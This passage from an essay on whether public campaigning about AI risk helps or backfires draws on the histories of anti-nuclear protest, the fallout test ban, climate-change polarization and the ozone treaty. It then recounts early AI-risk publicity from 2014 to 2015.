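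Four countries are too few to settle the matter, but Kolb compared a larger number. For each country, he worked out what share of its planned or built reactors it had cancelled or closed before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. He found that the strength of a protest movement had no significant effect by itself, although he was writing from a German foundation that funds such movements and had no obvious reason to play down big demonstrations. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people protested at Malville, the site of an experimental French reactor. The protest ended in violence, the movement never fully recovered, and the government carried on almost as before. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had only moderate protests and never built a reactor. The Danish prime minister shelved his plans in August 1976 after opinion polls showed that the public was hostile to them.

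Anti-nuclear movements did best where politicians disagreed about nuclear power, where the public disliked it and where the country had not yet spent much on reactors. These factors tend to go together, and Kolb's figures can't show whether protest divided the politicians or just benefited from their divisions. In West Germany, protest probably helped divide them. Clashes at the Brokdorf site in late 1976 turned nuclear power into a national issue, and regional branches of both governing parties then came out against it. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982.

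Conflict among politicians gave anti-nuclear protesters their influence, which is awkward for people who want a public campaign on AI without a political fight. However, the conflict didn't follow the usual party lines, as parties in government tended to favour nuclear power and parties in opposition tended to criticise it, whether they were on the left or the right.

### Why reactor building slowed

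Protest grew while construction costs were rising and demand was weakening, so campaigners can easily get too much of the credit or blame. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) studied seven countries that had built 58% of the world's reactors and found that costs stopped falling and began to rise quickly in the late 1960s and 1970s. Mass protest came too late to explain the start of that change.

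*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed study of the American plants, examined five decades of data and found many causes of rising costs inside the industry. According to MIT News, the study found that later plants of an existing design cost more than the first, although practice should have made them cheaper. Van Doren's review of the study, *Nuclear Power*, notes that costs more than doubled each time the country's total capacity doubled. Workers were installing less steel and concrete per hour, and more than half of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as supervising labour. Safety rules accounted for only part of the growing cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors.

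Protest encouraged some of the rule changes that regulators made during construction, which forced crews to wait or redo work. It is hard to blame protesters for badly run building sites, however.

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear power has to become more expensive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected figures for 349 reactors and found that costs rose much less outside the United States, and fell in some places and periods. They concluded that the technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused them of cherry-picking data and including misleading figures from early demonstration reactors.

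In their reply, Koomey and colleagues object that Lovering and colleagues used "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if the builders could finish it in a single night, which leaves out interest. A utility that borrows to build a reactor pays interest for every year that it stands unfinished, so overnight costs miss much of the expense that opponents can add by causing delay. According to an estimate quoted by Kolb, a kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity in West Germany cost 14.7 pfennigs and would have cost 6.1 without court-ordered delays and changes in safety requirements. But that estimate combines the effects of lawsuits and safety improvements, and regulators would surely have demanded some of those improvements anyway.

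Delay also did more damage because electricity use grew more slowly after 1973 than planners had forecast. A utility still waiting for a permit could cancel its reactor in light of the new forecasts, while one that had finished on time was already committed.

Accidents explain less of the American slowdown than people often assume. American utilities placed their last reactor orders in 1978, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered since 1974. The accident did make unfinished plants far more expensive, and *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, written for the Breakthrough Institute by a co-author of the 349-reactor study, attributes the end of American reactor building to the rise in costs that followed it. Protest seems to have sped up the decline of an American programme that was already failing.

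### Germany's phase-out

Germany's decision to close working reactors is a much stronger case against the campaigners, because construction costs played no part in it. In 2000, a coalition of the Social Democrats and the Greens, who had come partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, agreed to give up nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Then, on 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans demonstrated in the following weeks, and Merkel's government took eight reactors offline and restored a 2022 deadline for closing the rest. That May, Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that the country's plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been.

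Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the closures cost $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. They trained a machine learning model on hourly records from German power stations to predict how much each station would have generated between 2011 and 2017 if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

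The version that Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022 gives a lower cost range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, so the draft's death toll may also be too high. Most of the cost still comes from air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. The estimate depends on what Germany burned instead. If it had closed coal plants first, far fewer people would have died. The yearly cost also falls as wind and solar replace coal.

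This is the clearest case in either nuclear campaign of public pressure leading to a policy that caused deaths. Officials gave in to the movement, as European governments did over GM food. An AI campaigner could take this as proof that protest works, but it should worry anyone who isn't sure the AI campaign is asking for the right thing.

### Where nuclear power stands in 2026

German public opinion on nuclear power has shifted faster than the government can change its policy. Nine in ten Germans supported the phase-out in 2011, according to the Bertelsmann Foundation, and 81% still did in 2015. *German poll* (Shelton, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey in which 55% favoured a return to nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the phase-out a "serious strategic mistake". But when European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen used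 similar words at a summit in March 2026, Merz answered that a return was impossible, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026).

The last German reactor closed in 2023. The Estonian broadcaster ERR reports that Merz's Social Democratic coalition partners oppose new plants, and that without them he would need the support of the far-right AfD for a majority, which he refuses to rely on. The head of RWE, Germany's largest energy company, says that no supplier of small reactors can guarantee a price and a completion date. One nuclear specialist thinks engineers could still restore some of the plants they are now dismantling.

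American opinion has also moved towards nuclear power. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found 59% support for more plants, up from 43% five years earlier. Donald Trump has issued four executive orders to expand nuclear capacity, and members of both parties in Congress support expansion. Some of the change is a recovery, since Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) found that 61% favoured using nuclear energy, one point below the record set in 2010, the year before Fukushima. *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), a survey by the climate advocacy group ecoAmerica, found that concern about safety and waste has eased since 2018 and that cost remains a main worry.

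The loud public campaign against nuclear power does not seem to have split Americans into lasting partisan camps. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) found that the parties differ less over nuclear power than over any of the other five energy sources in the survey. The gap was 10 points for nuclear power and 59 for wind, which never faced a protest movement of comparable size. Men and women differ far more over nuclear power than the parties do, with 74% of men and 44% of women in Pew's survey wanting more plants. Many Americans also still resist construction nearby, and 53% told Gallup they would oppose a plant in their own area.

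### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, and it exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died that September. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for both making the bombs and judging whether fallout was safe, told the public not to worry.

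Scientists had already tried working through Congress. After 1945 a new federation of atomic scientists lobbied for civilian control of nuclear energy, with some early success. This quiet lobbying did not protect its members from guilt by association. Issues in Science and Technology recounts how the FBI and a congressional committee then pursued them, leaking selectively and accusing some of communist sympathies. Officials often refused to show the scientists' lawyers the relevant files, citing national security.

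Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954, took the fallout question to the public. In May 1957 he, the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed it within weeks, and in January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a version with more than 9,000 signatures from around the world. He also wrote a popular book and debated Edward Teller, a physicist who had led the push for the hydrogen bomb, on television.

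The attacks on Pauling were harsher than anything in the GM dispute. President Eisenhower suggested to reporters that the protest looked organised and that some of the scientists were speaking outside their field. In 1958, under pressure, Pauling gave up the chairmanship of his division at the California Institute of Technology. Two years later a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused.

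The scientific disagreement was narrower than it sounded. Pauling assumed that harm rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose, and multiplied a tiny risk by the world's population to estimate many thousands of victims. Teller and a colleague told readers that fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. A tiny risk to each person can still add up to many deaths, so much of the argument was about whether governments were entitled to impose that risk. Pauling stated his totals with more certainty than the evidence allowed. But the US National Academy of Sciences had reported in 1956 that any dose of radiation could cause genetic damage, although it thought fallout a much smaller source of exposure than medical X-rays. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers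 among Americans.

The campaign also produced some of the evidence. From the end of 1958, Commoner and other scientists and doctors in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's milk teeth. By 1961 they could show that strontium-90, a radioactive element that the tests released and that collects in bone, had been building up in children born during the 1950s. The result was easy for parents to understand, and specialists could check it.

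The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years from late 1958. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the three countries negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which outlawed tests in the air, in space and underwater. The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that governments accepted these limits reluctantly and largely because of public pressure. He quotes Eisenhower telling advisers in 1958 that world opinion did more than thermonuclear weapons to oblige the United States to follow certain policies. John F. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said that Pauling and two protest groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace, deserved much of the credit for moving Kennedy towards a ban.

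Wittner supports disarmament, and there are other explanations for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Kennedy also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China, and the superpowers had learned to test underground. These factors help explain why the treaty came in 1963, but they explain less well why it dealt with fallout, which the public had complained about.

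Insiders did much of the work on the test ban. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to detect secret tests, and Kennedy's advisers and diplomats settled the terms. Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. This is close to the division of labour Elmore wants for AI.

Many of the campaign's leaders wanted to end the arms race, but they had won public support by talking about fallout in milk and children's bones, so most people lost interest once the tests moved underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. AI campaigners who win support by talking about jobs and children could likewise get laws on jobs and children while the race to build more powerful systems continues.

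### Choosing the comparison

People who warn against public outreach on AI usually mention GM food and nuclear power and seldom mention fallout from nuclear testing. A list of campaigns that experts now regret can show that outreach sometimes goes badly, but it can't show how often. When campaigners turn out to be right, their demands become ordinary policy and people forget that anyone campaigned for them. The ozone treaty of 1987, for instance, followed years of public concern about spray cans. Supporters of outreach can make the opposite mistake by listing only famous victories, and both sides leave out the many campaigns that changed nothing.

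Academic research has a similar problem. Kolb complains that scholars mostly study strong or successful movements, and that almost every comparison of anti-nuclear protest draws its cases from France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, the four countries Kitschelt compared. A researcher who looked only at those countries would miss that modest movements in Denmark and Ireland helped to keep nuclear power out altogether.

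Judgements about who was right also change. In 2011 nine in ten Germans would have counted the anti-nuclear movement among the successes. The case against the movement became much stronger as people learned more about climate change and air pollution, which few protesters or officials considered in 1975. A fairer method is to pick comparisons by features people could see at the time, such as how many of the relevant scientists supported the campaign, what the public would lose if it succeeded and whether anyone could check that governments were complying.

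Warnings about AI resemble those about fallout more than those about GM food in their scientific support, because prominent researchers raised the alarm about work in their own or a neighbouring field. AI is closer to nuclear power in what the public stands to lose from restrictions. Ending open-air tests took nothing away from ordinary people, whereas closing reactors meant burning more coal, and a halt to AI development could delay new medicines. The danger of AI is also harder to demonstrate than that of fallout, because chemists could measure strontium in teeth but nobody can measure the probability of losing control of a future AI system.

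Compliance may be the hardest of the three. The 1963 treaty banned the kinds of test that countries could detect from outside each other's borders. It left out underground tests, largely because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. A treaty to halt the training of more powerful AI systems would have to cover work inside data centres, which is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion in the open air.

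## Climate change and the split between political parties

Climate change became a lasting party issue in the United States, unlike nuclear power. In 1990 Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about global warming. By 2010 they were further apart on it than on any other national problem Gallup asked about, including health care and illegal immigration. Over the same twenty years, climate scientists became much more certain that people were causing the warming.

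### How the gap opened

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988, when scientists warned Congress about it. In *A Cooling Climate for Change*, Guber (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they worried about six environmental problems, including global warming. She added up each person's answers into a score from 0 to 18, then estimated the gap in scores between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat who were alike in age, education, income, race and gender. The gap was about 1 point in 1990, 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 points in 2010.

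Gallup also asks whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The table shows the percentage in each party who said yes. Guber gives the figures for 1998, McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming*, give those for 2001 to 2010, and the latest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

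| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46 | 47 |
| 2001 | 60 | 49 |
| 2004 | 57 | 42 |
| 2006 | 70 | 45 |
| 2007 | 70 | 46 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 |
| 2009 | 68 | 32 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 |

Until 2008, most of the change was among Democrats, although accounts of the split usually describe Republicans turning against the science. The Democratic figure rose by 30 points in ten years, while the Republican figure fell by about 5. The Republican figure then fell 13 points in two years, and in 2026 it was almost the same as in 2010.

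Democrats and Republicans have kept moving apart on the cause of warming. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was mainly responsible. In March 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%. The gap was 32 points in 2008 and 42 in 2013, according to a study quoted in Common Dreams' *The Real Solution To Climate Polarization* (2016).

Fewer people in both parties say humans are causing warming when a survey lets them answer that they are unsure or that there is no solid evidence of warming. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report a Pew survey in which 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans blamed human activity. Overall, 48% did, and that figure has stayed between 45% and 53% since 2016. The gap between the parties was never smaller than 46 points in those ten years, which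 the stable national average doesn't show.

Climate experts moved toward agreement while the political parties split. In 1995 the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, wrote cautiously of a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and by 2021 it called that influence unequivocal. Reviews of the scientific literature now put agreement on human-caused warming at 97% or more. If bitter public quarrels tended to split experts, climate scientists should have split too.

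The quarrel may also have harmed the science by discouraging open criticism. One LessWrong commenter, who had followed a sceptical blog about past climates for years, thought researchers in that field had become afraid to admit errors or criticise colleagues in public because conservative media would use anything they said. This is one outsider's impression, but if it is right, surveys of expert agreement would not detect the problem and might even show more agreement because of it.

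### Cues from party leaders

In the 1970s, members of Congress were voting along party lines on the environment, but party made little difference to what ordinary Americans thought about it. According to Guber, the first sign that voters were following came in 1997, during the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after the debate and found that overall opinion had hardly changed, but people had begun to move towards the views of the leaders they trusted.

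Political scientists call this following a party cue, a signal from a party's leaders that voters use to infer what their side thinks. Cues from the other party can also push voters away. A Republican who keeps hearing Democratic leaders demand action on the climate may conclude that the whole subject belongs to Democrats.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether this happened. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They used software to measure several possible influences on scepticism in news coverage from the same period, including how often it carried messages from each party's leaders, or "party cues". Scepticism among Republicans moved with these cues, especially those from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Democratic leaders provoked a backlash.

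Opinion and news coverage can move together for other reasons. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that congressional attention to climate change followed news stories and outside events. The same events could have affected voters directly. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited online. Such an experiment can show that a cue changes people's answers that day, but not that years of cues produced the split between the parties.

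Many conservatives doubt evolution as well as climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but had no bearing on their doubts about evolution. This difference suggests that a general distrust of science alone doesn't explain their doubts about climate change. Tesler also found, in comparisons across periods and countries and in an experiment, that opinion on warming depended heavily on how common ideological cues were.

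Party cues also explain why the parties disagree most among people who say they know the subject well. McCright and Dunlap pooled ten years of Gallup polls and found that 79% of Democrats who said they understood global warming very well thought its effects had begun, compared with 62% of other Democrats. Among Republicans, 37% of those who claimed a very good understanding thought so, compared with 44% of the rest. People who follow an issue closely hear more about both the science and their party's position.

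### Organised doubt

Environmentalists more often blame the fossil fuel industry. McCright and Dunlap trace a coordinated campaign to the early 1990s, when conservative foundations and think tanks, some with money from oil and coal companies, set out to discredit the evidence for warming. They promoted a few dissenting scientists. Journalists who thought fairness meant quoting both sides gave those scientists far more coverage than their work merited. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders there also attacked climate science.

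Nobody seriously disputes that fossil fuel companies campaigned against climate science, but the timing of their campaign doesn't match the party split in the polls well. In 1998, after years of campaigning, Republicans were as likely as Democrats to say that warming had begun. Most of the companies then stopped attacking the science, though ExxonMobil notably did not, and the gap between the parties opened in the following decade. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a long-standing critic of the environmental movement, argues that even conservative news outlets carried a mix of views, and that Republicans overwhelmingly heard about the climate from politicians they already disliked.

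The industry may still be partly responsible. Its campaign may have worked mainly on politicians, by giving Republican leaders scientific-sounding reasons to oppose a policy they already disliked, and voters may then have picked up the doubt from those leaders some years later. McCright and Dunlap also say that attacks on the science, along with heavy industry lobbying, increased again once Barack Obama took office in 2009, just as Republican belief was falling. All of Merkley and Stecula's abstracted measures of opinion are consistent with companies persuading politicians, who in turn led voters, so their result doesn't show who first persuaded the politicians.

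### Reasoning that protects one's identity

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues proposed a third explanation. One person's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on it, but that person can lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. People therefore benefit from believing what their group believes, even though everyone would be better off if the public followed the best evidence.

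*The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2012) found that the people with the most scientific knowledge and the best technical reasoning were the most divided along cultural lines. This is evidence against the idea that ignorance causes the conflict over climate change. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, people who were less concerned about the climate answered 12.6 of 22 science questions correctly on average, and people who were more concerned answered 12.3. People on both sides who could reason well seem to have used that ability to defend their side.

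This can't be the whole explanation, since Republicans cared just as much about their friends in 1990, when they worried about global warming as much as Democrats did. Cues from party leaders are the best-supported explanation for how opinions on global warming became a sign of party membership. Kahan's work helps to explain why the split then lasted and why more information did not close it.

### Did the publicity cause the split?

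Of these researchers, Guber comes closest to blaming public outreach itself. In 2006 Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, released *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary about global warming. The film won an Academy Award in 2007, and Gore and the IPCC shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Guber finds it tempting to conclude that Gore's campaign emboldened the opposition, and she warns that efforts to draw attention to an issue often provoke resistance. She notes that the share of Americans who said there was solid evidence of warming fell from 77% to 59% in the years after the film, with most of the drop among Republicans.

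Gallup's yearly figures show a somewhat different pattern. Gallup runs its environment poll each March, so the 2006 poll came just before the film's release and the 2007 poll just after it won the Academy Award. Between those polls, the share of Republicans who believed warming had begun went from 45% to 46%. It fell 4 points by 2008 and another 10 by 2009, after a year in which the economy collapsed and Obama won the presidency promising to limit emissions. Each poll reached only a few hundred Republicans, so the 4-point drop could be chance, but the 10-point drop is less likely to be.

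At first the publicity seemed to work. *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S.*, an article in the magazine *Environment*, says that by 2008 public concern had risen to its highest level since the late 1990s. Jaffe (2018), a lawyer who has worked with environmental groups, recalls that in 2008 leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed about the implications of the research. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, had his own plan to cap emissions. The agreement broke down when a Democratic government tried to pass a climate law.

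Guber's other evidence also makes it hard to blame Gore for everything. Worry about air and water pollution, which his film wasn't about, fell over the same years as worry about global warming. The recession may have left people with less attention for the environment, whatever Gore did.

Gore is also not typical of campaigners in general. He had been the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, so whenever he warned about climate change, he also signalled where his party stood. His example is a good reason not to let a politician become a campaign's main spokesperson, but it is much weaker evidence about campaigns by scientists or parents with no party affiliation.

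Merkley and Stecula's finding also weakens the case for working only with officials. Limiting emissions required a law passed by Congress, and party leaders were going to take positions on anything so expensive. Advocates who had approached only officials would have postponed that fight, but they could hardly have avoided it. They might have been better off if Republican leaders had committed to a limit first, which advocates can sometimes arrange by working directly with officials.

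### Telling people what scientists think

Many climate communicators have told the public that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, thinking this would avoid the split between parties. Most people underestimate how far climate scientists agree, and they can accept the figure without changing their values or party.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports the largest international experiment on communicating this consensus. The researchers recruited 10,527 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One read the 97% message, another also read that 88% of surveyed IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis, and a control group read neither.

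Before reading anything, 72% of participants underestimated the consensus, and the average estimate was about 12 points too low. The 97% message raised these estimates by 0.47 standard deviations relative to the control group. It had much smaller effects on people's own beliefs about climate change (0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations) and on worry (0.05). It did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the line about a crisis made no difference.

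The message led people who distrusted climate scientists, and people on the right, to correct their estimates more than others did, partly because they had more to correct. Both results were encouraging and contradicted the researchers' written predictions, which were that the message would work better on people who trusted climate scientists and equally well on the left and the right. The results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Kahan's theory, in which people reject any fact that threatens their group. They are compatible with a weaker version, because people can accept that scientists agree without changing their own minds very much.

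The samples were not representative. About two thirds of participants had a university degree, more than four fifths lived in towns or cities, and country samples ranged from 634 people in Germany to 9 in Lebanon. The experiment also measured answers immediately after a single message. But the results match two earlier reviews of such experiments, mostly conducted in the United States, so the basic pattern seems reliable. Telling people about expert agreement does a little good and no apparent harm, but it does not lead them to demand laws.

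The 2016 study quoted by Common Dreams gave a related reason for scepticism. Climate campaigners had spent years rewording their message to appeal to conservatives, yet the gap between the parties had kept growing. People spend a few minutes with a well-worded message but hear from their party's leaders for years.

A more basic problem with using this method for AI is that no figure comparable to the 97% agreement on climate change exists for the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Climate researchers spent decades reaching that agreement.

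### Britain and the ozone layer

If party leaders create the split, countries whose leaders agree should have a smaller one. Britain is a reasonable test. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, warned the United Nations about climate change in 1989. In 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which set a binding target for cutting emissions, and only a handful of members voted against it. British Conservatives have been less worried about the climate than Labour voters, but the two have never been as far apart as Republicans and Democrats. Tesler's comparison across countries also found a link between what leaders say and conservatives' doubts about climate change.

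News coverage may explain part of the difference. McCright and Dunlap cite research showing that American newspapers were more likely than those in other rich countries to present climate science as uncertain. Knowledge of the consensus probably doesn't explain the difference. In the 27-country experiment, the American sample had the smallest share of people who underestimated scientific agreement, at 58%, compared with 84% in the Chinese sample.

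Britain may soon provide a harder test of the research on party cues. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act 2008. If the research is right, Conservative voters should become more sceptical about climate change in the next few years, even if the science and campaigners' behaviour stay the same.

The campaign to protect the ozone layer is a still more useful comparison, because Americans were at the centre of it and it did not split them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. They took their warning to the press and called for a ban, although nobody had yet measured any damage to the ozone layer. Shoppers began buying fewer spray cans. In 1975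 the maker of Johnson wax said it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans.

The chemical industry resisted. DuPont, the largest producer, argued in newspaper advertisements that the theory was unproven. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut production. Ronald Reagan, a Republican president who disliked regulation, supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously in 1988.

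Here scientists took a technical subject to the public, against a rich industry, and the political parties didn't split over it. Publicity alone is therefore not enough to cause a split. The consumer pressure also came more than a decade before the treaty, so it can't have been a reaction to what governments had already decided.

But CFCs were much easier to give up than fossil fuels. People could switch to a roll-on deodorant, and DuPont stood to make money from substitutes. Limits on fossil fuel emissions affect how almost everybody travels and heats their home, so politicians have far more to fight over. American parties were also much less divided in the 1970s and 1980s than they are as an AI campaign begins, though nuclear power shows that even now they don't split over every technology.

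### The lesson for AI

Seth Herd, who researched cognitive biases in academia and now works on AI safety, drew the climate comparison in the LessWrong post on AI scares. He does not want campaigners to stay silent. He thinks the public will join the argument anyway, and that people do not yet hold strong or partisan opinions on extinction from AI, so there is still time to persuade them. He mostly advises campaigners to treat their audience with respect, give them time to think, and avoid sounding more certain than they can justify, because a listener who hears that doom is 99% likely will stop listening before the explanation.

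This is sensible advice for a conversation with a sceptical researcher, but it probably isn't enough to prevent a party split, because voters respond to who is speaking and which side they are on. Even a courteous senator can give the other party a reason to disagree. On this evidence, campaigners should care more about recruiting trusted people from both parties early and keeping either party's leaders from claiming the issue as their own.

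An earlier exchange among AI writers was closer to the research. It took place soon after Andrew Yang, who had talked about AI more than most politicians, dropped out of the Democratic primary in 2020. One participant suggested that if Yang had won the nomination, Donald Trump might have taken the opposite position on AI, and Trump's supporters might have followed. Another answered that parties are coalitions, and that people who want political power for a cause usually find it easier to join an existing coalition than to build a new one, which drives their opponents into the other party. If that is right, campaigners will be most tempted to accept a party's help just as their campaign starts to matter.

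They also discussed whether AI companies would behave like oil companies. At the time, the companies had publicly accepted some of the worries about AI, which might remove one source of conflict. The other participant suspected that the companies had recruited the optimists and intimidated the pessimists into silence. Since then, investors and executives have begun spending heavily on elections, but they support friendly candidates, who need not all belong to one party.

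Some people on the same forum think it is foolish to try to avoid polarization at all. One argued that a split wins over half the population, and that half may be enough to win when circumstances are favorable. The climate movement's record gives this view some support. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without one Republican vote, and the movement might have achieved nothing if it had waited for the parties to agree. Worry about the climate is also close to its record high, with 44% of Americans telling Gallup that they worry a great deal, though only 6% of Republicans do.

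But in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of that law's tax credits early, also on party lines. Kennedy and Pula write that the Trump administration has withdrawn from climate agreements and weakened limits on power plants and cars. Another forum member replied that support from half the public would be "dangerously bad" for AI, because it would make safety researchers feel important without giving them enough power to achieve what they needed.

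The reply is stronger for AI than for the climate. A few years of lower emissions leave less carbon dioxide in the air even if the next government abandons the policy, and the solar panels that subsidies helped make cheaper stay cheaper. A few years of safety testing have much less lasting benefit if the next government stops the testing just as companies begin training more dangerous systems. Someone who expects the danger soon, under a government already sympathetic to their cause, could still reasonably accept a party split, but anyone who expects to need the same rules under several governments should be far more reluctant.

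Campaigners may not be able to choose whether AI risk divides the parties. The two parties had clearly not yet settled on opposite sides in 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. But leading Republicans and Democrats also agreed about the climate in 2008, and within two years their voters were about 40 points apart.

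## The first wave of publicity about AI risk, 2014 to 2017

A philosopher, a physicist and a businessman first brought AI risk to a mass audience. None of them was running for office, and neither American party took up the subject. Technology writers, a think tank and some AI researchers ridiculed the concern, while AI safety research was gaining funding and respectability.

Before 2014, research on AI risk had little support. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, which doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. Even wanting to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking, seemed odd. Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI, recalled that in 2014 people were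 afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project (Fortune, 2025).

### From a best-seller to an open letter

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues published a newspaper article prompted by a Hollywood film about AI. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history", according to a University of Nottingham blog post. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far cleverer than people might pursue a badly specified goal, and that its makers might get no second chance to correct it. The book became a best-seller, although The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes it as dense.

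In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, that developing it was like "summoning the demon", and that governments should perhaps oversee it. *Newsletter 2015*, from the University of Georgia's AI institute, credits him with setting off the run of alarming articles. In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that AI could "spell the end of the human race".

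Such warnings were still a small part of what people read about AI. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs from thirty years of the New York Times. Coverage of AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, well before Bostrom's book, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, but the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years. That count is probably too high, because the researchers included a mention even if only one of three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on another topic, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

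The open letter of January 2015 came out of a private meeting in Puerto Rico, where about 70 researchers spent three days with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute invited no journalists and would not release a full list of attendees. On 11 January it published the letter, which Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives in full. The signatories recommended more research on making AI reliable and beneficial. They did not mention extinction or ask for any new law, and their most ominous phrase was "potential pitfalls". According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by a Cambridge research centre, the first signatories included the president of the AAAI and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind.

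Hawking and Musk had also signed the letter, and many editors focused their headlines on them. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, told readers of the technology site CNET that experts were working to "stave off the worst". Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) carried a picture of the Terminator. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was false, since nobody had promised to do less research. The article itself summarised the letter fairly before returning to Hawking's remark about the end of the human race. Some coverage was sober throughout, including the news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). But although researchers had written about as mild a letter as they could, for other researchers, much of the public still encountered it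 as a warning of doom.

### Ridicule and rebuttal

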